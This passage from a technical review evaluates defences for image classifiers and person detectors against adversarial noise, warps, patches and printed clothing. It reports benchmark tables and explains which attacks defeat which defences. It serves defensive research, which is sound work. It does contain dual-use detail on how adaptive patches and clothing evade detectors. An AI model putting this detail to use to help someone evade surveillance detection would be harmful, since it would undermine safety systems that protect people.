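where L_T and L_S are the average worst-case losses over T and S, σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The reasoning is short. The most damaging image in T and the most damaging image in S both belong to T, so their features differ by at most the variation over T, and the loss can grow by at most ρσ times that difference.

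The developer can't compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore add an "expansion function" s, which turns variation within the trained family into a limit on variation in the larger set:

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)\quad\Rightarrow\quad L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

The function s must increase with its input, approach zero as its input does, and apply to every feature extractor under consideration. If such a function exists, making the features vary less within the trained family lowers the limit on extra loss outside that family.

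T must contain S, but a limit for T also applies to any part of it. If T includes both warps and noise, for example, an attacker who uses only warps can't do more damage than one who may choose between them. It is harder to establish that s exists. A model trained only on clean images has a variation of zero over S, whatever it does elsewhere, so no such function can exist in general. Dai and colleagues proved that one exists for norm-bounded noise when the features are a linear function of the pixels and that function does not respond vastly more strongly in some directions than in others. They have no proof for neural networks. They measured variation in 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 for each of two trained families, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise, and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope was a sufficient limit in every case. But those measurements covered only noise, and Dai and colleagues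 warn that the bound can be quite loose. The bound suggests a way to train, but nobody could base a certificate on it.

### Keeping features steady

The training method that follows from the bound is variation regularization. It adds a penalty to ordinary adversarial training:

$$\min_{f=g\circ h}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L\big(f(x'),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

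Training runs the usual search for the most damaging change, plus a second search that adjusts two altered copies of the image together to push their features as far apart as possible. The update then lowers the loss plus λ times the distance between those features. In the main experiments, the feature extractor h is the entire network, so the features are its final scores for each class.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the warp column, the attacker may use the trained noise or a warp. In the last column, the attacker may also use stronger ℓ∞ or ℓ2 noise, or recolouring.

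| Training | Clean (%) | Trained noise | Noise or warp | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| ℓ∞ noise, λ = 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| ℓ2 noise | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| ℓ2 noise, λ = 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |

The penalty protects against warps, which were not used in training. It lowers clean accuracy by about three points with ℓ2 training and about ten with ℓ∞ training. But the ℓ∞-trained model became no better against ℓ2 noise (24.9% before and 24.4% after). On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, clean accuracy fell six points, while accuracy under "any attack" rose only about one, from 2.4% to 3.5%. The second search also slows training, and a developer has to choose λ without seeing the attacks it is supposed to help against.

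### Training on a perceptual distance

Another approach is to make S large enough to include most changes that people would barely notice. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose perceptual attack defeated noise-trained models, also trained models on such attacks. The attack must keep the altered image within a set LPIPS distance of the original. LPIPS compares a fixed network's internal activations on the two images.

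Dai and colleagues list 27.8% accuracy for this training at a budget of 1 when the attacker could use ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, a warp or recolouring, compared with 1.0% for training on ℓ∞ noise. Against warps alone, the model reached 64.5%, higher than the model trained on warps. This breadth came with lower accuracy elsewhere. The model scored 71.6% on clean images and only 28.7% under ℓ∞ noise, where the ℓ∞-trained model did far better.

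Part of this success is coverage rather than transfer, since the perceptual set, as Dai and colleagues point out, already contains much of what the other attacks can do. The training also protected poorly against attacks from its own family. The strongest perceptual attack reduced accuracy to 9.8%, even with half the budget used in training. Adding variation regularization raised that figure to 30.8% without lowering clean accuracy. At the smaller training budget of 0.5, it raised accuracy under the four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy only from 86.6% to 85.1%, but protection against ℓ∞ noise fell by seven points. None of this addresses printed stickers, whose large, obvious changes fall outside any budget meant for unnoticeable ones.

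### Training on several families at once

If a developer can list the likely attack families, the simplest remedy is to train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh tested two ways of doing this. The "average" method attacks each training image once per family and trains on all the results. The "maximum" method makes the same attacks but trains only on the result with the highest loss for each image.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment also shows how much the conflict reduces robustness on real images. Specialists reached 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise and 66.2% under ℓ1 noise. With no conflict, a single model could therefore reach at most 66.2% against an attacker who picks the better of the two attacks for each image. Maximum training reached 61.1%, about five points below that limit, and average training reached 59.4%. The ℓ∞ specialist reached only 16.4%, so training on both families recovered most of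 the possible protection. Both jointly trained models had 100% accuracy on the training set, so Tramèr and Boneh suspected that the models were memorising images because they couldn't find features that resist both attacks.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved the search itself. Average and maximum training run a separate attack for each family, so no attack makes use of the extra room that the other families allow. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds a single attack:

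1. Start with the unaltered image and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Make three candidate steps from the same point: an equal step in every pixel value (for ℓ∞), a step along the gradient (for ℓ2) and a step in only the few most influential values (for ℓ1).
3. Pull each candidate back inside its own budget.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and repeat from there, 50 times in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

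The table shows CIFAR-10 results with attack budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

| Training | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| Maximum | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
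| Average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Multi steepest descent scores less than three points below the ℓ∞ specialist on ℓ∞ noise and is three times as accurate as that specialist under all three attacks. Its clean accuracy is nine points below that of the ℓ2-trained model. Maximum training should be the best method if each attack finds its true worst case, but it did worse than average training here and better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that both simple methods are unreliable and hard to tune.

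Adversarial training already takes a lot of computation, and with average and maximum training the amount grows in proportion to the number of families. Multi steepest descent shares one gradient among the candidates but still evaluates each of them at every step. It also relies on every family being a change added to the pixels, with a simple rule for bringing that change back within the budget, so it would be harder to extend to warps or patterned clothing.

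In one small test, Maini and colleagues trained a digit classifier on only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise. Its accuracy under ℓ2 noise was just two points lower than that of a classifier trained on all three families. This is an easy case, because ℓ2 noise is intermediate between the other two. The test also used only gradient-based attacks, which overstated the robustness of digit classifiers in their other experiments. They say there is no principled reason to expect protection against attacks not used in training.

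An attacker can also combine families that the developer covered separately. Tramèr and Boneh tested a CIFAR-10 model that was 65.7% accurate against an attacker who had to choose between ℓ∞ noise and a small rotation or shift. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could split the budget between the two on the same image. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Testing each known attack separately would not reveal this weakness.

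By 2026, researchers were trying to ease the conflict by using different parts of the network for different attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable mix of specialised subnetworks ("experts"). On ImageNet-100, it reached 39.65% accuracy under all three kinds of norm-bounded noise, a modest gain over the 35.84% reached by multi steepest descent, a method from 2019.

Xie and colleagues try to defend against noise and colour attacks together, which is a harder combination. Noise mostly affects fine detail and colour shifts mostly affect broad areas, so their system uses the pattern of detail to estimate the kind of attack, then sends the image to one of six experts. Tested on CIFAR-100 against two noise attacks and five colour attacks, it averaged 31.9% accuracy, compared with 25.6% for the best alternatives. One earlier joint method had 25.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise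 but only 2.9% under a colour attack called ACE, and another had 4.7% and 30.3%. The new system had 13.6% and 37.4%, so it still lost almost half of the noise protection that a specialist has. Attacks designed to mislead the routing as well as the classification did no extra damage. However, all seven attacks were used in training, so these results don't directly show how well the system would handle an eighth.

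### Cleaning or rejecting attacked images

Purification tries to remove the attack from the image and leaves the classifier unchanged. A typical version adds random noise to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise with a generative model that has learned what ordinary images look like. Because this model can learn from clean images alone, the defence need not be tied to one attack family. AToP, the system by Lin and colleagues, also trains the purifier on attacked images so that the cleaned results are easier to classify.

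High scores for purifiers need careful checking. To attack a purifier properly, the tester has to compute how a small pixel change affects the final answer through the whole cleaning process, which may involve many random steps. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues, who found that earlier tests had calculated these gradients incorrectly and tried too few random draws. When both errors were corrected, the apparent robustness of purifiers based on diffusion models (generators that work by removing noise step by step) collapsed, even with a majority vote over several cleaned copies. A second research group independently confirmed the result. This does not prove that every purifier fails, but a figure like AToP's 56.4% under warps is reliable only if the attack used to measure it was carried out properly.

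*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) purifies images using a model that hides parts of an image and reconstructs them from the visible parts. They found that faint adversarial noise badly disrupts the connections this model makes between parts of an image, so their method adjusts the image until the connections look normal again. They report the best results to date on four datasets, including under adaptive attacks. Given what happened to earlier purifiers, it would be sensible to wait for other groups to attack the method before relying on it.

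A system can also refuse to classify an image that looks manipulated. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) was trained on images made with two attack methods and scored between 93.5% and 97.5% accuracy on four others. These scores are very high for attacks left out of training, but they are not comparable with the classification figures above, because detecting an attack is a different task from naming the object. One of the four, the Carlini–Wagner attack, also adds small pixel noise, so it differs from the training attacks more in its search method than in the kind of change it makes. A competing detector did slightly better on another of the four, with 94.5% against 93.5%.

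False alarms would be a serious problem in use. On the Carlini–Wagner attack, the detector caught every attacked image, but 5% of its alarms were false (95% precision). If half the test images were attacked, as the reported figures suggest, the detector raised an alarm on about one clean image in twenty. At that rate, if one image in a thousand were attacked, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real one. The attacked images in this comparison were made to fool only a classifier, but an attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool both.

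### Updating a model after a new attack appears

Because unknown attacks are hard to prepare for, some researchers argue for planning how to respond to them. Dai and Xiang (2024), in *Position*, say that, in addition to being robust, a defence should come with a way to adapt the model quickly to new attacks, which they call resilience. In the version of the problem they study, the developer updates the deployed model each time they learn what a new attack can change.

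There is a strong case for updating a model after someone publishes a new attack. The developer can then generate examples of the attack and train on them, which helps a great deal even against warps. Updating also lets the developer avoid losing accuracy on clean images to protect against attacks that may never come.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) develops a method for adding protection as new attacks appear. The developer first trains the model on the attacks known at launch, then continues training from the existing weights when a new attack appears. A regularization penalty helps the model keep its earlier protection during this process, and can also make the initial model more robust. In one experiment, the initial training used only an attack that overlays coloured polygons. Adding the penalty at a strength of 0.5 raised average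 accuracy over twelve attacks from 34.6% to 43.3%, and accuracy under the worst attack for each image from zero to 6.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.1% to 72.0%. Talluri notes that continual training helps a model retain earlier protection but does not guarantee protection against kinds of attack outside its training.

Adaptation is a weak basis for a certificate issued in advance, because the model stays vulnerable until someone notices the new attack, describes it well enough to reproduce it and installs an update. An attacker who keeps a method secret can prolong that period indefinitely. The update also changes the weights, so earlier test results and robustness proofs no longer automatically apply, and the new version needs testing against the old attacks as well as the new one. A certificate could still cover the developer's ability to respond, for example by setting a maximum time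 between the report of an attack and a tested update. That would be useful to a buyer, but it is a promise about future maintenance, and the camera could still miss the first person who uses a new attack.

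## Does training on adversarial patches protect against other patches and printed clothing?

Training on patches can protect a detector against other patches, but ordinary patch training does little against printed clothing. In one 2025 experiment, a person detector trained only on square patches did no better than an undefended one against a new patch and missed almost everyone in adversarial clothing. Adding faint noise to the whole image and splitting the patches into scattered pieces gave much better results. Even then, the protection varies a lot between detectors and is weaker against patterns that cover most of the body.

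### The mask and the placement of patches

Patch training uses the same min-max formula as noise training, with the mask M that confines the changes to the patch. In the *PBCAT* work, Li and colleagues write it for detectors as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \operatorname{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta_p\odot M\rVert_\infty\le\beta} L_d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_p\odot M),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, and L_d is the detector's loss, which covers both the labels and the positions of the boxes. The formula allows changes of up to the full range of pixel values. In their main experiments, however, Li and colleagues set the limit β to 64/255, about a quarter of the range, so the person's own clothes still show through the training patches.

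A detector also has to output the position of each object, which creates a shortcut that classifiers don't have. If every training patch sits at the same point in a person's box, the detector can use the patch to work out where the box is. Li and colleagues call this information leakage. To reduce it, they draw the centre of each patch at random from a bell curve around the centre of the box. Each box has a 50% chance of getting a patch, so the detector also trains on objects without patches.

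Training on patches can also cause false alarms. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, warn that if too many people in the training images carry patches, the detector starts to treat a patch as part of a person and may report people where there are only patches. They put patches on about a quarter of the people during training. In their tests, they also paste patches at random places in the image, which exposes a detector that has learned to make this mistake.

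### Early experiments on classifiers

Researchers first tried patch training on classifiers, where each image usually has one object and needs only one patch. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) studied how much the patch's location matters. They used 32×32-pixel images of German traffic signs and 8×8-pixel patches that could not cover the centre of the sign. Some of their attacks also searched for the best location by moving the patch two pixels at a time whenever that increased the loss.

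The table shows the percentage of signs that each classifier got wrong under attack.

| Training | Patch in one fixed place | Random places | Optimised places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| Patches with random content | 6.7 | 69.2 | 79.9 |
| Adversarial patches, one fixed place | 3.0 | 85.6 | 93.9 |
| Adversarial patches, random places | 3.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| Adversarial patches, optimised places | 3.1 | 7.6 | 10.4 |

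Training with the patch always in the same corner gave excellent protection there and almost none elsewhere. It did worse than training on meaningless patches in random places. Varying the location solved most of the problem, and none of the patch training meaningfully reduced accuracy on clean signs.

CIFAR-10 was much harder, and the best model still got 45.1% of images wrong under the strongest attack. The results also depended heavily on how long the attacker searched. The model trained on randomly placed patches had an error rate of 18.1% when the attack took 100 steps and 57.2% when it took 1,000, so a test that stopped at 100 steps would have made the model look far safer than it was.

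Protection carried over better between shapes. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained classifiers on adversarial rectangles, then tested them on simulated attacks with eyeglass frames on faces and stickers on stop signs. They placed each training rectangle by sliding a plain grey one over the image and choosing the spot where it most harmed classification, then optimised its content. The resulting classifier recognised over 90% of the attacked stop signs, whereas the best noise-trained one recognised fewer than half. The test had only 40 stop signs, but the face experiments gave similar results. A face classifier trained with rectangles covering about 10% of the image stayed highly robust to patches covering 20%. Training with a long rectangle or a square of similar area worked about equally well for faces, but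 the square was clearly better for stop signs.

### How PBCAT trains a detector

These methods are expensive to apply to detectors, because each object needs its own search. By Li and colleagues' count, the method of Rao and colleagues would need n × k × (1 + t) passes through the network for one optimisation step, with n objects, k attack steps and t candidate moves per step. For five people, 25 steps and four moves, that is 625 passes. PBCAT needs one. It also adds faint noise over the whole image, because clothing covers a much larger area than a patch. The combined change is

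$$\delta=\operatorname{Apply}(\delta_p\odot M,\,x)+\delta_g,\qquad \lVert\delta_g\rVert_\infty\le\tfrac{4}{255},$$

where δ_p is the patch, δ_g is the noise, and "Apply" pastes the patch onto the image x. Training then works like this:

1. Run the detector on a batch of images with the current patches and noise. A single backward pass computes how the loss would respond to each pixel and to each weight.
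2. Update the weights to lower the loss.
3. Move the patch and noise values in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any that exceed their limits.
4. Place a square patch at random in each chosen box, and divide it into a grid of 64 smaller squares.
5. Keep the 32 squares with the largest average gradients, where changes should affect the loss most. Paste them onto the image, add the noise and repeat.

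Each side of the whole patch is about 28% of the box's diagonal. For a person 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, each side is 89 pixels, and the remaining half of the patch covers about 13% of the box. Training Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for noise training.

### What PBCAT achieved

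Li and colleagues trained a detector on everyday photographs with 80 categories of object, then tested how well it found people under three attacks. AdvPatch puts a square patch on the body. AdvTexture is the repeating pattern that Hu and colleagues printed on clothes in 2022, and AdvCaT is a camouflage pattern limited to four typical colours. The clothing tests used computer-rendered people. All three attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker knew about the defence and designed the pattern to beat it.

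The scores are AP50, a version of average precision that runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed people and false alarms. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The "clean" column uses the same photographs as AdvPatch.

| Faster R-CNN with | Clean | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi (finds and fills in suspicious areas) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
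| FNC (limits unusually strong internal signals) | 96.8 | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| ℓ∞ training | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT roughly doubled the AdvTexture score of noise training and lost less than one point on clean images. None of the ten defences in the comparison that did not use noise training scored above 6.0 on either type of clothing, though they were designed for patches. Noise training did far better on clothing, even though its training images contained no visible patterns.

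Patch training itself looks less effective in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. The table combines the ablation results with the relevant rows from the main results.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
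| PBCAT, pieces chosen at random | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| PBCAT, pieces chosen by gradient | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone gave practically no protection, even against AdvPatch, which is itself a square patch. This may be partly because the training patches were limited to 64/255, while AdvPatch can use much stronger colours. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because square patches raised the AdvPatch score from 56.1 to 72.8 when noise was also present.

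Adding square patches to noise training seems to have weakened protection against adversarial clothing. The AdvCaT score was 20 points lower than with noise training alone, a drop of half. The noise-only detector came from an earlier project by the same group, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but a drop that large is hard to dismiss. It suggests that a developer who adds patches to a noise-trained detector could improve its patch score while making it more vulnerable to clothing.

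Choosing the pieces by gradient turned this loss into a large gain, while scattering randomly chosen pieces left the AdvTexture score at 14.2. In a version with 16 pieces, training on patches with sides twice as long cut the AdvTexture score from 50.8 to 24.6 and the AdvPatch score from 78.3 to 63.4. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from. If so, training on shirt-sized patches would not be enough to protect a detector against printed clothing.

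Li and colleagues report an AdvTexture score of 63.3 for the full method in the ablation but 60.2 in the main results. They do not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusions.

The method's sensitivity to its settings is more of a concern. Keeping 70% of the pieces instead of 50% lowered the AdvTexture score from 60.2 to 19.0, and treating each pixel as its own piece lowered it to 20.4. Li and colleagues justify their settings with results on AdvPatch, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, the same three attacks they use to measure success. So although the clothing never appeared in the training images, it may have influenced the design. I expect somewhat lower scores on clothing that wasn't used to choose the settings.

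### Other detectors and less constrained clothing

The gains are uneven on other types of detector, such as FCOS, which finds objects in a single stage, and DN-DETR, which is based on the transformer, the network design behind language models.

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | ℓ∞ noise | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
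| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | ℓ∞ noise | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT beat noise training in every column, but its weakness depended on the detector. With PBCAT, FCOS does fairly well against AdvTexture and badly against AdvCaT, while DN-DETR does the opposite, scoring only 16.8 under AdvTexture. On FCOS, PBCAT was only about four points better than ordinary training against AdvPatch. A good result on one detector is therefore weak evidence of how the same training will work on another, and an assessor would have to test the detector that is for sale.

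Li and colleagues left out YOLO, a family of fast detectors that *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes as widely used in video surveillance and autonomous driving. PBCAT starts from a network already adversarially trained on a large image collection, and no such network was available for YOLO's custom designs. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues worked around this by giving YOLOv8 a more standard network before noise training, but its AP50 on clean images was only 66.3, compared with 96.0 for their noise-trained Faster R-CNN.

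The same 2026 work also casts doubt on whether patches need to be in the training data at all. Its defence breaks the image down into detail at several scales, blurs areas where the detail is unusually strong, and passes the result to a noise-trained detector. Low-contrast patterns can avoid the blurring, but noise training already gives some protection against them. On Faster R-CNN, this combination scored 88.0 under AdvPatch, 70.1 under AdvTexture and 54.6 under AdvCaT. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with PBCAT directly, but their scores for noise training alone are within two points of those in the PBCAT work, so the two sets of results are probably comparable. If so, the new defence is about ten points better than PBCAT on AdvPatch and AdvTexture and slightly worse on AdvCaT. The full version makes the detector about two and a half times slower.

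AdvTexture and AdvCaT both restrict the attacker, since AdvTexture's pattern has to repeat and AdvCaT's has to look like camouflage. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed these restrictions and optimised every point of a shirt and trousers separately. A noise-trained Faster R-CNN scored 5.97 against these clothes, far below its 30.5 and 39.6 in the PBCAT comparison. Li and colleagues did not test PBCAT against such clothing, so its score of 60.2 is for one restricted pattern and may greatly overstate its protection against clothing in general.

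### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

A developer might hope to close the remaining gaps by attacking the detector, retraining it on the successful patches, and repeating the process. Bayer and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer IOSB research institute in Germany, tried this on YOLOv10. In each round they optimised new patches against the latest detector, then trained a detector on those patches for the next round. They compared four settings, which combined two choices:

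- The developer trains on either one new patch per round or three.
- The developer either uses only the newest patches or also keeps all the earlier ones.

In each round, they made four more patches with the same procedure and detector and kept them out of training for use in testing. This tests new patch content with the same method of attack. Their score is an average precision from 0 to 1 that requires more exact boxes than AP50, so the two are not comparable. The original detector scored 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 when plain grey patches covered part of each chosen person. They therefore measured how much further the score fell when an adversarial patch replaced the grey one.

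When each round of training used one new patch and no earlier ones, the average further loss was 0.10 and the largest was 0.16. Retraining helped against first-round patches, but later patches did more damage. With three patches per round, detectors handled the newest patches better but lost some of their resistance to previous ones. For example, a second-round detector did worse against first-round patches than the first-round detector did. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training data fixed this. However, no setting fully restored the detector's score to its level with grey patches, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

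That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. Within each round the training patches were fixed images, whereas PBCAT and most other adversarial training methods generate new attacks as the weights change. A detector can learn to recognise one or three fixed patterns without learning much about patches in general. The training patches were also larger relative to the person than those in the test, which Bayer and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the results. The experiment does show that retraining on a handful of known patches, which is probably what many developers would do after an incident, leaves the detector vulnerable to new patches made in the same way.

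### Training on many kinds of patch

More varied training data gives better protection. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors and built a dataset of 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. Most of the defences leave the detector unchanged and try to find and remove patches before the image reaches it. Two have mathematical guarantees under strict assumptions about the patches.

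Zheng and colleagues retrained three of the patch finders on the new dataset and tested them on seven attacks. AP50 for people rose by 15.09 points on average. Two of the seven attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, were not in the training data.

| Patch finder | AdvCloak, before | AdvCloak, after | AdvTshirt, before | AdvTshirt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.3 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
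| NAPGuard | 52.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 70.9 |

The average gain was about 29 points on the two unseen attacks and about 10 on the other five, where the defences already did fairly well. Varied training therefore helps against new patches, but not reliably. With the same training data, SAC gained 67 points on AdvCloak and Ad-YOLO only four.

Patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon, were harder to remove. Earlier researchers had attributed this to a lack of fine, high-contrast detail. Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking patches differ little from other patches in such detail, and argue that the defences fail because their training data contained too few natural-looking patches. Retraining raised NAPGuard's score on one natural-looking attack from 71.4 to 85.7, which fits this explanation. However, these patches are much weaker attacks. Without any defence,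 the detectors averaged over 70 against them, compared with 34 against AdvPatch.

Most of the benchmark's patches target the undefended detectors, so they test whether a defence can stop an attacker who doesn't know about it. When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks against the defences themselves, many of the defences became much less effective. The attacks easily bypassed SAC, the defence that had gained most from retraining on AdvCloak. Smoother patches got past another defence, which detects abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

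A defence called PAD held up well. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to optimise. This result is weak evidence of security, because the diffusion purifiers also looked robust until other researchers computed their gradients correctly. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video.

### Which differences between patches matter

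A change in a patch's position is the easiest to prepare for. A model trained with patches in only one position fails when they appear elsewhere, but placing them randomly during training removes most of the problem. The number of patches also matters little, at least for defences that remove them. With YOLOv3, Zheng and colleagues found that NAPGuard's score fell only from 87.4 with one patch to 83.1 with three. It is less clear whether protection carries over to other shapes. Training on rectangles worked against glasses and stickers in the classifier experiments, but Zheng and colleagues found that some patch finders did much worse on irregular shapes because they look for rectangles.

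Training on adversarial patches gives mixed protection against patches with new content. Varied training data helps against patches from other attack methods, but the Fraunhofer detectors remained vulnerable to new patches from the same method they had trained on. Attackers also keep changing what a patch is designed to do. Yan and colleagues optimise theirs to simultaneously lower the detector's confidence, shift its boxes and disrupt the step that removes duplicate boxes. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combines patches with ordinary image noise.

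Attacks that cover more of the person are much harder to defend against. In the standard AdvPatch test, each side of the patch is a fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's box, so the patch covers about 13% of a box 100 pixels wide and 300 tall. FNC raised the score of Faster R-CNN from 37 to at least 53 at this size. But in the 2025 clothing study, Zhang and colleagues found that FNC no longer helped when they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and tall, which is about 30% of the same box. Noise training has a similar weakness. In the 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues, a noise-trained Faster R-CNN scored 55.5 under AdvPatch but 9.6 under AdvTshirt, which covers more of the body and bends with the fabric. Patch tests should therefore state the largest area they used, since a defence that scores well when the patch covers 13% of the box may fail at 30%.

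Which detector the attacker designs against can matter even more than the area. In the 2025 study, the noise-trained Faster R-CNN scored 62.7 against clothing designed to fool the undefended detector, but only 6.0 against clothing designed to fool the noise-trained detector itself. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which defence is in use. Zhang and colleagues optimised one set of clothes against three versions of the detector: undefended, noise-trained and protected by FNC. All nine defences in the study scored 17.2 or lower against these clothes, including seven that were not used to design them.

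## Does the protection hold under noise, weather and real-world viewing conditions?

Protection can weaken a lot when viewing conditions change, even if the attack stays the same. Adversarially trained classifiers have usually performed better than ordinary ones under random noise and blur, but worse under fog and low contrast. Noise also appears to make some adversarial patches more effective. Digital tests aren't enough to establish whether protection holds in the real world, because printed attacks on real cars have been both much less and much more effective than earlier results suggested.

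### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Researchers test how well vision systems handle ordinary image damage using CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, copies of two standard image collections with 15 kinds of corruption applied at five levels of severity. These corruptions are not designed to mislead a model, unlike the fog and snow in ImageNet-UA, which are optimised to do so.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tried to explain an earlier finding that adversarial training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C under every type of noise and many types of blur, but lowered it under fog and low contrast. Under the most severe contrast corruption, accuracy was 85.66% with ordinary training and 55.29% with adversarial training.

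Any image can be described as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness across the picture, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter the low frequencies. Random noise affects all frequencies equally, so it has proportionally more fine detail than a photograph, which is mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a model ignore fine detail and rely more on the broad patterns that fog disturbs.

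In experiments, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one when the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but the adversarially trained model did far better with high-frequency noise. Filtering out fine detail before classification improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and low contrast.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues also trained a model on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%.

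Later experiments found similar losses. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ℓ∞ training can greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially under fog and low contrast. In *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023), adversarial training lowered average accuracy under corruption by 6.3 points. The trained model scored 82.1% on one type of noise but 71% on fog. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 network designs. Those with higher adversarial robustness also tended to do better under every severe corruption except low contrast. This correlation can help a developer choose between designs, but it doesn't show that adversarial training improves any of them.

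The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports that its adversarially trained model gained an average of 0.57 points across 19 corruptions, but that average could hide a large loss in fog. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that low and middle frequencies contribute to the remaining weakness of adversarially trained models, which fits the 2019 explanation. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), one of the tested methods raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45.07% to 62.90% but lowered it in fog from 70.78% to 64.88%. The best pretrained networks in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* performed well under blur on two datasets. These results don't show whether large pretrained models still lose accuracy in fog after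 adversarial training.

Resistance to attacks and resistance to ordinary image corruption can also vary independently. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes vision transformers with progressively narrower internal layers. Their accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% along with their accuracy on clean images, while their adversarial robustness was low throughout. A good score on ordinary corruptions therefore doesn't show that a model can resist an attacker.

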